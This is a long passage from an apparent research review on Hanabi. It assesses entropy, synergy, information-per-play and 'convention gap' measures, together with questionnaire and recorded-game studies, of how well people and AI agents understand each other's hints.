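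RandomBot also has the lowest CI, which would make it the best agent under the reversed interpretation. Siu and colleagues again attribute this to its short games, which contain only a narrow range of situations. Comparing all agents over the same early turns would remove part of this effect. Among the other seven agents, HolmesBot has the highest CI at 0.118. The remaining six are between 0.103 and 0.107, a range no wider than the typical variation in a single agent's score.

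### Synergy

The measures above ignore whether a move succeeds. In *Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory*, Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth (2023) include the result. They consider one player's action, the other player's next action and whether this second action scores a point, has no effect on the score or is an error. Their method, partial information decomposition, splits the information that the two actions carry about the result into four parts:

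I(A,B;T) = unique to A + unique to B + shared + synergy

Here T is the result. Synergy is the information that only the two actions together provide. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and win if the coins match. Neither coin alone carries any information about whether they have won, but together the coins carry one bit, all of it synergy. If only the first coin decides the result, the bit is unique to that coin.

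Wollstadt and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in each setting with five rule-based agents, and grouped the actions into hints, plays and discards. The correlation between synergy and the average score was 0.90 in self-play, and 0.99 when the most successful agent played with the others. Each correlation is based on only about five data points, and some correlation is expected because synergy is calculated partly from the points scored. Wollstadt and colleagues acknowledge that, in Hanabi, synergy may add little to what the score already shows.

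Synergy could be more useful for finding out who is helping whom. When a strong agent played with a weak one, the results of the weak agent's actions showed more synergy than the results of the strong agent's actions. Wollstadt and colleagues interpret this as one-sided cooperation, with the strong agent helping the weak one. The hidden cards affect this measure through the results of plays, but the measure doesn't show what either player learned about the cards. For instance, a hint that correctly stops a partner from playing a bad card leads to no point and no error.

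### What players know about the cards they play

Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) introduced a simpler measure, information per play, in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*. It is the average fraction of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that a player knows when it plays the card. An agent that plays one card knowing both, one knowing only the colour and one knowing neither scores 0.5. A companion measure, communicativeness, is the share of turns on which an agent gives a hint when a token is available.

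Communicativeness describes only a habit, whereas information per play refers to hidden state because it counts known facts about the player's own hidden cards. But it measures how much the agent needs to know before it acts, not how much its actions tell a partner. Canaan and colleagues chose this measure partly because beginners usually play only cards they know everything about, while experienced players infer missing information from conventions or their partner's likely intentions.

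Three search runs each tested a million candidates to find the best rule-based agent at each of 400 combinations of information per play and communicativeness. The best agent in each run averaged about 20 points in self-play, with information per play between 0.70 and 0.80 and communicativeness between 0.50 and 0.60.

Skilled people play with much less information. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100,000 two-player games from a website whose players follow published conventions. Information per play was 0.44 and communicativeness 0.47. The 1,858 games that the team released had an average score of 23.4. These results fit the idea that conventions supply what the hints leave out, but a low value does not prove that there is a convention, because at the start of the game a player who knows only that a card is a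 1 can safely play it, and that play counts as 0.5.

Dizdarević and colleagues used both measures to check whether their "human proxies", programs trained to imitate these players and then to play more reliably, behaved like people. The two-player proxies had information per play of 0.43 and 0.44, and communicativeness of 0.45 and 0.48, almost the same as in the human games. This is weaker evidence than the close match suggests, because Canaan and colleagues found that agents from separate runs with nearly the same values on both measures chose the same action in only 62% of situations. In a more direct check, the proxies' preferred action matched the human player's in 63% of moves in new games, where several reasonable moves are often available.

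An agent's values can also change with its partner. Canaan and colleagues built an agent that estimated its partner's two values during play and switched to a strategy that suited them. When given the correct values, this agent could do better than one with a single general strategy. But it could not estimate them accurately, apparently because its own behaviour affected how its partner played. Values from games between AI agents may therefore not hold when one of the players is a person.

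### Language models as Hanabi players

Language models can state what they meant by a hint and how they understood one, so researchers can compare sender and receiver more directly. *LLM-Hanabi* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in five-player games. Whenever a model gave a hint, it recorded its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint. The receiver recorded its actual interpretation. After the game, another language model scored how well the receiver's interpretation matched the sender's reason, and how well the sender's prediction matched that interpretation.

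Across the 14 models, the game score had a correlation of 0.76 with interpreting hints correctly and 0.58 with predicting how a partner would interpret them. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will understand you. With so few models, that ranking is uncertain, and more capable models may simply do better at both the game and the written answers. Some models also interpreted hints well but did poorly in the game. Llama 3.3 70B scored 82 out of 100 for interpretation and 7 out of 100 in the game, while Qwen3 30B scored 73 and 20.

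All these models played poorly. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 30 out of 100, or 7.5 Hanabi points. In Dizdarević and colleagues' two-player tests with human proxies, describing the players' conventions in the instructions raised DeepSeek-R1's average from 5.4 points to 9.9. With three players, the description made almost no difference. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) warns that unstable test procedures may have led Hanabi benchmarks to underestimate language models. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in 2026 scored much higher, which also suggests that the 2025 results are a poor guide to current models.

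Liang and colleagues' measure comes closest of these to testing whether a receiver has understood the sender's intention. But it requires both players to explain themselves, which an agent that only chooses moves cannot do. It also assumes that each explanation is accurate, although the reason a model writes down may not be why it chose the hint.

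## Questionnaire studies: do the measures predict how people rate an AI teammate?

Siu and colleagues' 2021 study of two AI partners gave them a reason to look beyond the score, and they later tested whether information measures predict people's ratings.

### A preference the score did not explain

The 2021 study compared SmartBot, whose rules follow common human conventions, with the learning agent Other-Play. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. After each game, they rated twelve statements on a seven-point scale. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

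Neither happened. The scores did not differ significantly, and people favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight direct questions, including which agent they trusted more, understood more and found more reliable. They were split on the eighth, which asked about mental workload. Some players said Other-Play demanded little effort, but only because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

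Even people who did well with Other-Play preferred SmartBot. Three participants each scored 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

After each game, people rated teamwork and comfort higher with SmartBot than with Other-Play, but their answers to "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly between the two. The preference on trust appeared only when people compared the agents directly. The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play lower on several statements than the 10 less experienced players did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, which is harder with a partner whose moves do not fit the patterns they know.

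The study provides little evidence about predictability. The researchers measured it with the statement "The agent is not a reliable teammate", but a partner that always makes the same mistake is predictable without being reliable. Because the study compared only two agents, it also cannot show which of their many differences caused the preference.

The information measures also do not explain why people preferred SmartBot to Other-Play. In the games between AI agents that Siu and colleagues later ran, the two agents had almost the same action entropy, pair entropy, instantaneous coordination and context independence. Any simple formula based on these four values would predict nearly equal ratings. Other-Play also scored much higher than SmartBot with unfamiliar AI partners, so a prediction based on those scores would have wrongly favoured Other-Play. These values come from games without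 people, and an agent may behave differently with a human partner, but they suggest that the measures do not capture something people care about.

The measures don't capture what a hint means. According to the 2021 paper, some Other-Play agents name a colour to tell their partner to discard the fifth card. A person who expects a colour hint to mean "play this" will misread it. Such an agent can therefore inform a partner who knows its habits but mislead one who doesn't.

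### How 241 people rated eight agents

For the 2025 study, Siu and colleagues recruited 241 people to play with the eight agents they had chosen from the AI games. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers analyzed the last three. Leaving out the first game is sensible because scores in the 2021 study rose as people gained practice. This gave 482 person-agent pairings, or about 60 people per agent if the researchers divided them evenly.

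This time the seven-point questionnaire included a statement directly about predictability as well as one about trust. For the main analysis, Siu and colleagues combined these and four other statements about the agent into a single teamwork rating by adding up the answers. The paper gives the rating's range as 0 to 35, which must be slightly wrong because the sum of six seven-point answers spans 36 points. A small error in the stated range would not affect the correlations.

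The sum indicates reasonably well whether people liked an agent, but it cannot show whether an information measure predicts ratings of trust or predictability, because different answers can give the same total. Someone who rates an agent 7 for trust and 1 for predictability adds as much to the total as someone who rates it 4 for both. A measure could therefore be closely related to perceived predictability but only weakly related to the teamwork rating, or the reverse.

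Siu and colleagues then calculated how closely the teamwork rating followed each measure. For the measures from games between AI agents, they used each agent's average. Everyone who rated SmartBot therefore had the same value for instantaneous coordination, whatever had happened in their own games.

| Measure | Correlation with all eight agents | Correlation without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | −0.086 | 0.301 |
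| Pair entropy (action-response entropy) | 0.466 | 0.233 |
| Context independence | −0.028 | −0.218 |
| Instantaneous coordination, fitted with a parabola | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.350 | 0.203 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that the measure accounts for. Instantaneous coordination accounted for the most, 27% when the analysis included RandomBot and 11% without it. Pair entropy accounted for 22% and 5%, and the score for 12% and 4%. Even the best measure left most of the variation unexplained. Some of the remainder must come from people rating the same agent differently, which no measure with a single value per agent can predict.

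### How one agent changes the results

RandomBot has a large effect on every row of the table. Among the other seven agents, those with more varied actions tended to get higher ratings, but including RandomBot makes the correlation between action entropy and ratings slightly negative. RandomBot has the highest action entropy of the eight agents, so adding it could reverse the sign only if people gave it low ratings.

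Pair entropy shows the opposite pattern. RandomBot has the lowest pair entropy because its games are so short. Including its low ratings therefore doubles the correlation, from 0.233 to 0.466. Much of the apparent success of pair entropy thus comes from distinguishing an agent that plays at random from the others, and it is predictable without information theory that people will dislike such a teammate.

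The results without RandomBot are more useful to someone choosing among competent agents, but they are also much closer together. Ignoring signs, the five values range from 0.203 to 0.332, and the value for context independence is only slightly larger than the one for the score. Siu and colleagues expected the negative sign for context independence, since they treat low context independence as good.

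Siu and colleagues conclude that the diversity of an agent's actions predicts people's preferences better than the human-AI team's score does. Pair entropy predicts better than the score in both columns of the table, but action entropy does so only when RandomBot is excluded. With RandomBot excluded, the difference between pair entropy and the score is also small (0.233 compared with 0.203).

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this difference. Its appendix gives the correlation for pair entropy without RandomBot as 0.322 instead of 0.233. Pair entropy would be nearly as good a predictor as instantaneous coordination at 0.322, but worse than action entropy too at 0.233. The lower number seems more plausible, because context independence is almost exactly the reverse of pair entropy across these seven agents, and its correlation with the ratings is −0.218. The appendix also gives slightly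 different values for instantaneous coordination, 0.515 and 0.327, but these do not affect the comparison.

An agent whose actions vary a lot over a whole game may still do exactly what its partner expects in each situation, so a positive correlation between action entropy and ratings does not mean that people like unpredictable partners. To test whether people prefer predictable agents, researchers would have to compare the agent's moves with what people expected at the time, or at least analyse the answers to "The bot is predictable" separately.

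### Bad moves and questionable moves

None of the information measures in the table accounts for whether a move makes sense, so Siu and colleagues also looked at dominated actions. In game theory, an action is dominated if another available action is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. Examples in Hanabi include playing a card known not to fit, which loses a life, and discarding a card known to be playable. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* cites the 2025 study as evidence that people rate agents more negatively when they make such moves. Siu and colleagues list dominated actions and action diversity among the better predictors of people's preferences.

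This finding is easier to interpret than the ones about entropy. A player who uses a scarce hint token to point out a playable card has good reason to think less of the agent if it then discards that card. The player who complained in 2021 that the agent threw his information away described something similar. Siu and colleagues suggested at the time that developers could filter out obvious mistakes or penalise "trust-breaking" moves more heavily during training.

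People in the 2025 study could also press a "questionable move" button while playing. A press shows that the person doubted a move, which may have been a mistake or may have followed a convention the person didn't know. The presses would therefore include sensible signals that nobody understood, which the count of dominated actions would miss. A program can compute that count from a record of play without any human judgement, so a developer can use it before anyone has played with the agent.

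The button comes closer to measuring human understanding, but it is less useful for predicting ratings. The same person presses the button and fills in the questionnaire, so someone who dislikes an agent may be harsher in both. The count of dominated actions doesn't have this problem. Neither measure can show how much people learn from an agent's good moves.

### Why hundreds of ratings are not hundreds of tests

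The 2025 study has at most eight independent values for each measure from the AI games, so its correlations can't be tested as if there were 482 independent pairs of values. With that many pairs, a correlation of only 0.09 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Asking another thousand people about the same agents would give a better estimate of how popular each one is, but it would not add any independent values of measures such as action entropy.

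Researchers in other fields know this problem from experiments whose stimuli correspond to the agents in the Hanabi study. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments in which researchers play recorded calls to primates, testing 40 animals with two calls supports conclusions only about those two calls, not about the types of call they are supposed to represent. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* argues that in brain-imaging studies the sample of stimuli matters as much as the sample of people, because researchers want to generalise beyond both.

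A stricter test would use the average rating of each agent. The linear correlation between a measure and these averages would have to exceed 0.71 with eight agents, or 0.75 with seven, to be significant at the 5% level. We cannot compare the published correlations with these thresholds because they were calculated from individual ratings, which also vary because people disagree about the same agent. If differences between agents accounted for 10% of the variation in ratings, a measure that predicted every agent's average perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the individual ratings. A published value of 0.3 could therefore reflect a very strong relationship between a measure and the agents' average ratings, or one that arose by chance.

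The seven agents other than RandomBot are not fully independent either. Three of them come from off-belief learning, and these have the highest action entropies, the highest pair entropies and the lowest context independence of the seven. If people liked these agents for any reason, such as their literal reading of hints, the ratings would correlate with all three measures. HolmesBot has the lowest action entropy and pair entropy and the highest context independence, so if people disliked it because it played badly, that would push all three correlations in the same direction.

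The measures therefore overlap heavily. Across these seven agents, average action entropy and average pair entropy correlate at 0.94, and pair entropy and context independence correlate at −0.99. If one measure predicts the ratings, the others will tend to as well, so the data cannot show which one matters. Adding RandomBot reduces the correlation between the two entropies from 0.94 to about zero, another sign that the results depend heavily on a single agent.

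Instantaneous coordination has an additional advantage in the comparison. Siu and colleagues fitted it with a parabola, a curve of the form

rating = a + b × IC + c × IC²

where IC is instantaneous coordination. The other measures had only a and b. A parabola lets ratings rise and then fall as coordination increases, or fall and then rise, and there is a plausible reason to allow for this. An agent whose partner's moves have nothing to do with its own is hard to work with, but a very high value may reflect a rigid habit.

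The extra term also makes a good fit more likely by chance. If we shuffled the average ratings of eight agents at random, a straight line would still account for an average of one seventh of the variation between them, and a parabola for two sevenths. With seven agents, the shares are one sixth and one third. Comparing a parabola for one measure with straight lines for the others therefore favours the measure with the parabola, even if it is no better.

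The shape of the curve also depends on very few agents. Without RandomBot, the only agent with an instantaneous coordination below 0.27 is level 1 of off-belief learning, at 0.16, so the left side of the curve depends almost entirely on how people rated that agent. At the right end, the curve predicts nearly the same rating for HolmesBot and Any-Play, although Any-Play scores far better with other AI agents.

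Testing more agents would help most. For example, researchers could train several agents with each of many methods and have fewer people rate each agent. A statistical model could then treat both the people and the agents as samples from larger groups. A more demanding check would leave out one agent at a time, fit the measure to the rest and predict the missing agent's rating. The results look fragile because removing RandomBot reverses the direction of the correlation for action entropy.

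### Scales for cooperation and teaming

A single teamwork rating doesn't show what people like or dislike about a partner. In *More than Task Performance*, Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024) piloted two more detailed questionnaires with Hanabi. The validation study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), included 94 students. Each student played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers, and two with Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning agent trained by playing with Piers.

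Respondents use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate what a partner was like to work with during the games. Its final version has 14 statements, on matters such as whether the partner made its aims clear, was dependable, took account of shared information and behaved predictably. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about whether the two players felt like a team and what the partner and the respondent each contributed. Respondents answer each statement on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the averages for both scales and for three single statements from the first.

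| Rating | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaved predictably | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Made clear what it wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Was dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Teaming perception | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Felt like a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

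The partner that people found less predictable got lower ratings overall. The two agents' ratings differed by more than one standard deviation on both scales. The rule-based agent's ratings were close to the human partner's. They were slightly but significantly lower on cooperativity, and not significantly different on the teaming scale.

After the games but before the questionnaire, the researchers told participants whether their partner had been a person or an artificial agent. Participants may therefore have rated the human partner more generously because they knew it was human. This possible bias cannot explain the difference between the two artificial agents.

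It is less clear whether unpredictability caused that difference. The researchers expected the learned agent to be less predictable because it had developed its own way of playing, whereas Piers's rules came from human play. But they also expected it to play worse, because agents that train with a single partner tend to make more mistakes and lose more games with other partners. The study did not test how the ratings related to performance, so people may have disliked the learned agent because it was unpredictable, played badly, or both.

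Predictability does not stand out among the individual statements either. The learned agent averaged 1.4 points lower than the rule-based agent on predictability, about the same as the difference on the whole scale. The largest difference, 1.9 points, was for dependability. Predictability also cannot explain the human partner's small lead over the rule-based agent, because both averaged 3.7 on it.

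In ratings of the learned agent, the predictability statement also correlated less with the rest of the cooperativity scale than any other statement did. Its correlation with the other statements was 0.45, compared with 0.71 for the rule-based agent. This may be because some people could predict the learned agent well and expected it to waste their hints. If so, a rating of "predictable" is favourable for a competent partner but not necessarily for a poor one, which is a reason to analyse it separately from the rest of the questionnaire.

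People who rated an agent as transparent, understandable and predictable also tended to rate it as cooperative on a separate scale. The correlation was 0.76 for the rule-based agent and 0.62 for the learned one. In another of the validation studies, 182 people checked facts with different versions of a chatbot, and the correlations were between 0.62 and 0.74. But ratings of competence correlated with cooperativity about as strongly, and people answered all these questions in the same session, so a generally good or bad impression of a partner could have raised or lowered every answer.

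The teaming scale's overall score can hide what people think of a partner. People rated their own contribution at about 4.6 whichever partner they had. Including these ratings raised the learned agent's overall score to 3.3, although people rated the agent's contribution at only 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the scale's three parts separately. Splitting up the 2025 study's teamwork rating would also be useful, because separate results for trust and predictability could show whether any of the information measures is related to either.

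The validation study did not calculate entropies or coordination for its agents. Researchers could calculate them from the game records, but with two artificial agents they would again be comparing only two points.

### What happens in other games

Siu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other tasks. In 2021 they had already noted that Hanabi is unusual in how much the game's outcome depends on coordination. People may want different things from a teammate in a game where each player can score alone.

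The score can also matter more when the agents differ more in ability. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026), 66 people played a cooperative game with three AI partners. They earned an average reward of 476 with the best partner and 370 and 356 with the other two, and 48 of the 66 preferred the best one. The survey also asked about predictability and adaptability. The preferred agent had learned to predict its partner's movements, so people may have liked both the higher reward and how the agent adapted to them.

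Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such link with the score. In their game, a person and an AI agent moved around a circular field and caught moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each of the 287 participants tried two of five agents and chose which they preferred, once with up to five targets on the field and once with up to fifteen. One agent ignored what the person was doing and pursued the best targets for itself. With few targets, it produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons. Another agent was almost identical but avoided any target the person was already pursuing. Its team score was nearly as high, and people chose it 65% of the time.

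People disliked having their targets taken, at least when there were few targets, and falling far behind the agent in points. All the agents received similar average ratings for the statement "I understood the bot's intentions". The game's design may explain this, because a marker on the screen showed which target each player was pursuing. People could therefore clearly see even the least considerate agent's immediate goal and still object to it.

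When there were many targets, people choosing between the two agents they had tried were still more likely to pick the one whose intentions they felt they understood better, even though the agents' averages were about the same. Different people found different agents easier to understand, so a measure that assigns one value to each agent, as in the Hanabi study, would miss this effect.

Mayer and colleagues also compared how well game records and questionnaire answers predicted people's choices. A statistical model using scores, stolen targets and other records of play was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using the questionnaire answers, it was right 84% of the time with few targets and 81% with many. The game records were much less predictive even though they came from each person's own games, and so could reflect differences between people as well as between agents.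 They contained no measure of what a person had learned from the agent's moves.

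## Recorded games: what people read into an AI's hints

The record of a Hanabi game includes the players' moves and the order of the deck, so a researcher can replay the game, work out what each player could have known about their own cards at every turn, and check which of those cards were playable. Fukushima and colleagues use such records to calculate the convention gap, which compares how often plays actually fail with how often they would be expected to fail given only the literal content of the hints.

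### Predicting failures from the hints

When a player chooses a card to play, its literal failure probability, p̂, is the chance that it won't fit on its stack, given what the hints have stated and which cards the player can see. Over N plays,

gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if play i failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means that the plays failed less often than the hints alone predict.

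To find p̂, a program goes through every hand the player could be holding. A possible hand has to fit all the hints, including what they imply about the cards they did not point out: if a "red" hint skips a card, that card isn't red. Some hands are likelier than others because more copies of their cards are still unseen. The program therefore gives each possible hand x a weight W(x), proportional to the number of ways to deal it from the unseen cards, and calculates

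p̂ = [Σ W(x) over hands in which the chosen card is unplayable] / [Σ W(x) over all possible hands]

In the paper's example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5, and the player drew the rest of the hand after those hints. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The partner's hand and the discard pile together include one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3. Eight unseen cards fit the hints: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and the blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable. The other five cards would fail, so p̂ is 5/8. If plays like this one failed only one time in eight, the gap on them would be 50 percentage points.

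Hints about the other cards in the hand matter too. If they identify one of those cards as the last unseen red 1, the chosen card cannot be a red 1. Ignoring such links would have raised the gap for pairs of people from 26.2 to 28.2 points.

### Why literal hints give a gap of zero

Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle makes every order of the deck equally likely.
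- The partner's choices depend on the order of the deck only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint points out.
- The player acts only on the record of the game so far, which includes the partner's visible cards.

The proof applies Bayes' rule to the order of the deck. All the orders that fit what the player has seen were equally likely at the start, by the first condition. The partner was equally likely to act as they did under each of these orders, by the second condition, and so was the player, by the third. The orders therefore remain equally likely after both have acted. The share of these orders in which the chosen card is unplayable is p̂, so p̂ is the true probability of failure. Each play still either succeeds or fails, but the average difference between prediction and outcome approaches zero over many plays.

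This holds however the player chooses cards. A reckless player has more predicted failures than a cautious one, but also more real ones. If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a gap between the two counts that persists over many games must come from the partner, whose choices depended on the hidden cards in some way beyond the literal content of the hints.

The second condition is strict. A partner can meet it by picking one of the player's cards at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. The chance of a "red" hint is then half the share of red cards in the hand, and the hint reveals how many red cards there are. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards breaks the condition, even if the two players have never agreed on a convention.

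Suppose a player hears "green" before the green stack has started, when the literal failure probability is about 70%. If the partner gives this hint only for playable cards and the player plays them all, no play fails and the gap is about +70 points. If the partner gives it only for cards the player should keep and the player plays them all, every play fails and the gap is about −30 points. The hint is informative in both cases, but only the first player has understood it. The gap is therefore evidence of signalling, but it isn't enough by itself to show listening.

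Fukushima and colleagues checked the result in about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, and the gap was −0.01 points. One simulated player always played the newest card that its partner had pointed out in the latest hint. Its gap was −0.1 points with a partner that hinted at random, but +15.5 points with one that hinted at playable cards. The player followed the same fixed rule both times, so a large gap doesn't require reasoning about the partner's intentions.

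Records of human play may not satisfy the third condition, because players might have chatted or noticed how long a partner took to move. *Operationalizing Intentionality to Play Hanabi With Human Players* (2020) describes agents that treat the timing of a person's actions as additional information.

### Three ways to choose a hint

The records of people playing with AI partners come from an experiment on how an agent should choose its hints. *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) compared three rule-based agents.

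The first, Outer, follows an earlier design by Hirotaka Osawa. It looks for a playable card in the partner's hand that it can tell the partner something new about. If there is no such card, it gives new information about a random card.

Eger and colleagues thought people would misread such hints. They drew on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued that people expect what others tell them to be relevant and unambiguous. Suppose a player has four red cards, none of them playable. Pointing out all four conveys a lot of literal information, but a person will probably wonder why the partner mentioned them and conclude that one is playable.

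The second agent, Intentional, chooses hints for their likely effect. It first decides what the person should do with each card: play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it only if convenient. It then predicts the person's response to every possible hint, assuming they will play a card the hint points out if it could be playable, and otherwise discard it if it could be expendable. Intentional rejects any hint that would lead the person to play or discard the wrong card. It scores the remaining hints by how many useful plays and discards they should produce, and gives the one with the highest score. This prediction rule is an observer model, like those behind legibility scores, but it predicts what a person will do instead of what they will believe.

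The third agent, Full, chooses hints the same way and also applies the rule to the hints it receives. Full plays a hinted card if it could be playable, whereas Outer and Intentional wait until the card is certain to be playable.

In games between the agents, Full averaged 17.1 points with a copy of itself and 14.6 with Intentional, but only 6.9 with Outer, because Full read a purpose into Outer's random hints. Intentional averaged 12.6 with a copy of itself, about the same as Outer's 12.8. Intentional gave purposeful hints but did not act on those it received, so both players often waited for information that never came. Self-play scores alone would therefore have shown no benefit from choosing hints for their effect.

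Each of the 224 participants played a first game with one of the three agents, chosen at random, and could then play more. In the first games, people scored significantly higher with Intentional than with Full or Outer. The difference between Full and Outer was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Over all 1,211 games, people scored significantly higher with Full than with Outer, and about the same with Full as with Intentional. As people played more, their results improved slightly with Full but got worse with Outer. Eger and colleagues suggest that people had learned to expect purposeful hints, which Outer didn't give. The later games were voluntary, though, so the change may partly reflect who kept playing.

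### How often people's plays fail

The public data set that Eger and colleagues later released includes further games, but only from people who agreed to share them. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 of its games, with 228 participants. To study pairs of people, they used 425 games from February 2026 on the website hanab.live. They removed unfinished games and, as far as they could, plays by bots. They also simulated 4,900 games between seven simple rule-based agents.

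The table shows what happened to the cards people and agents chose to play. Its last column shows how often plays would have failed if the player had instead chosen the card in hand with the lowest literal failure probability. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) | Failures with the safest-looking card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
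| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 15.6% |
| People with AI agents | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 27.5% |
| – with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 22.5% |
| – with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 23.0% |
| – with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 35.8% |
| AI agents with AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 8.4% |

In human pairs, players often chose a card that looked riskier on the literal content of the hints over the one that looked safest, and they lost far fewer lives as a result. This is better evidence of listening than the gap itself, because it compares two cards that the same player held on the same turn. Players were also doing more than following the latest hint, since 26.7% of their plays would have failed if they had always played the newest card it pointed out.

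Some of their plays are hard to explain without conventions. In 5% of plays, they chose a card that no hint had pointed out. These plays were predicted to fail 68.5% of the time but failed only 22.3% of the time. This pattern would appear if players used a hint about one card to mean "play a different one." When people with AI partners played such cards, 84.3% of the plays failed, more than the 72.2% predicted. This is probably because the agents hinted at playable cards first, so a card they had not mentioned was likely to be a bad one.

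The result for AI pairs is weaker evidence than it seems. In 82% of their plays, the hints and visible cards had already proved that the card was playable, so the predicted and actual failure rates both had to be zero. Four of the seven agents never took a risk, so their gap would be zero whatever their partners' hints conveyed. Several of these agents deliberately hint at playable cards. For risky plays alone, the gap is +45.2 points for human pairs, +25.2 for people with AI agents and −3.5 for AI pairs. One very reckless agent accounts for the negative value; without its plays, the overall gap for AI pairs is +0.06.

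The difference between human and AI partners is also hard to interpret. The hanab.live pairs played on a site with a shared system of conventions, while Eger and colleagues had recruited people nine years earlier through social media and board-game forums. The two groups' gaps might have differed even if everyone had played with the same partners.

Comparing the three agents avoids this problem, because the server picked an agent at random for each game. Among the 69 people who played with both Full and Outer, the gap was 16.0 points higher with Full on average, and it was higher for 57 of them. Among the 64 who played with both Intentional and Outer, it was 18.8 points higher with Intentional on average, and higher for 58 of them. Among people who played at least three games with each agent in the pair, the gap was higher with Full for all 22 and higher with Intentional for 20 of 21.

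These within-person comparisons matter because two participants supplied 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played only two games. If every participant counts equally, the gap is +14.6 points overall, +19.4 with Full, +19.7 with Intentional and +4.9 with Outer. Leaving out the two most active participants only changes the pooled gap from +16.4 to +16.8. Outer has the smallest gap in every version of the analysis, but the order of Full and Intentional depends on how we weight the participants.

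### More information, worse plays

By one reasonable measure, Outer's hints contained more information, so a lack of information may not explain its results. Fukushima and colleagues counted how many identities each card in the person's hand could still have before and after a hint, and calculated the share that the hint ruled out.

| | Outer | Intentional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities ruled out, whole hand | 39.0% | 36.2% | 36.5% |
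| Identities ruled out, hinted cards only | 68.4% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Cards pointed out per hint | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Hinted cards that were playable | 43.5% | 59.3% | 57.4% |
| Failures when the person's next action was a play | 30.8% | 8.3% | 7.6% |

Outer's hints ruled out the most identities, yet the plays that followed them failed about four times as often.

This is partly because hints that point out more cards usually rule out more identities. At the start of a game, if we ignore the partner's visible cards, each of a player's five cards has 25 possible identities, 125 in total. A "red" hint that points out one card leaves that card with 5 identities and the other four with 20 each, so it rules out 40 of the 125, or 32%. If the hint points out four cards, it rules out 85, or 68%. But the player must then guess which of the four to play, if any, whereas the one-card hint directs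 attention to a single card.

On the hinted cards alone, Outer's hints ruled out less than the other agents' hints did, and that version of the measure would have ranked the agents correctly. But neither version accounts for whether the hinted cards were playable, which is what the person needed to know. Both are also only rough substitutes for information in bits, because they count every identity equally, although a card is three times as likely to be a particular 1 as a particular 5 at the start of the game.

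People seem to have read all three agents' hints in much the same way, although Outer's hints were much less reliable as a sign that a card was playable. They played a card immediately after 60% of Outer's hints, compared with 57% of Full's and 56% of Intentional's. When they played within a turn or two of a hint, they chose the most recently hinted card 90% of the time with Outer, 94% with Full and 93% with Intentional.

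People's choice of cards supports this reading. With Outer, the cards they played had an average literal failure probability of 40.6%, while the safest-looking cards in their hands averaged 33.4%. People took similar risks with Full and Intentional, and the cards they chose failed less often than the safest-looking ones would have. With Outer, the chosen cards failed at about the same rate as the safest-looking ones would have. People were apparently looking for intentions that often weren't behind Outer's hints.

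The data cannot show whether people thought about why the agent gave a hint or simply followed a rule such as "play what the partner mentions". That rule works well with Full and Intentional because those agents expect their partner to follow it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the agent without telling the person and see how quickly the person adapts.

### Agents that infer more from a hint

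Another test used agents trained by off-belief learning, which infer more from each other's actions at each higher level. Fukushima and colleagues had a trained agent from each of five levels play 1,000 games with a copy of itself.

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
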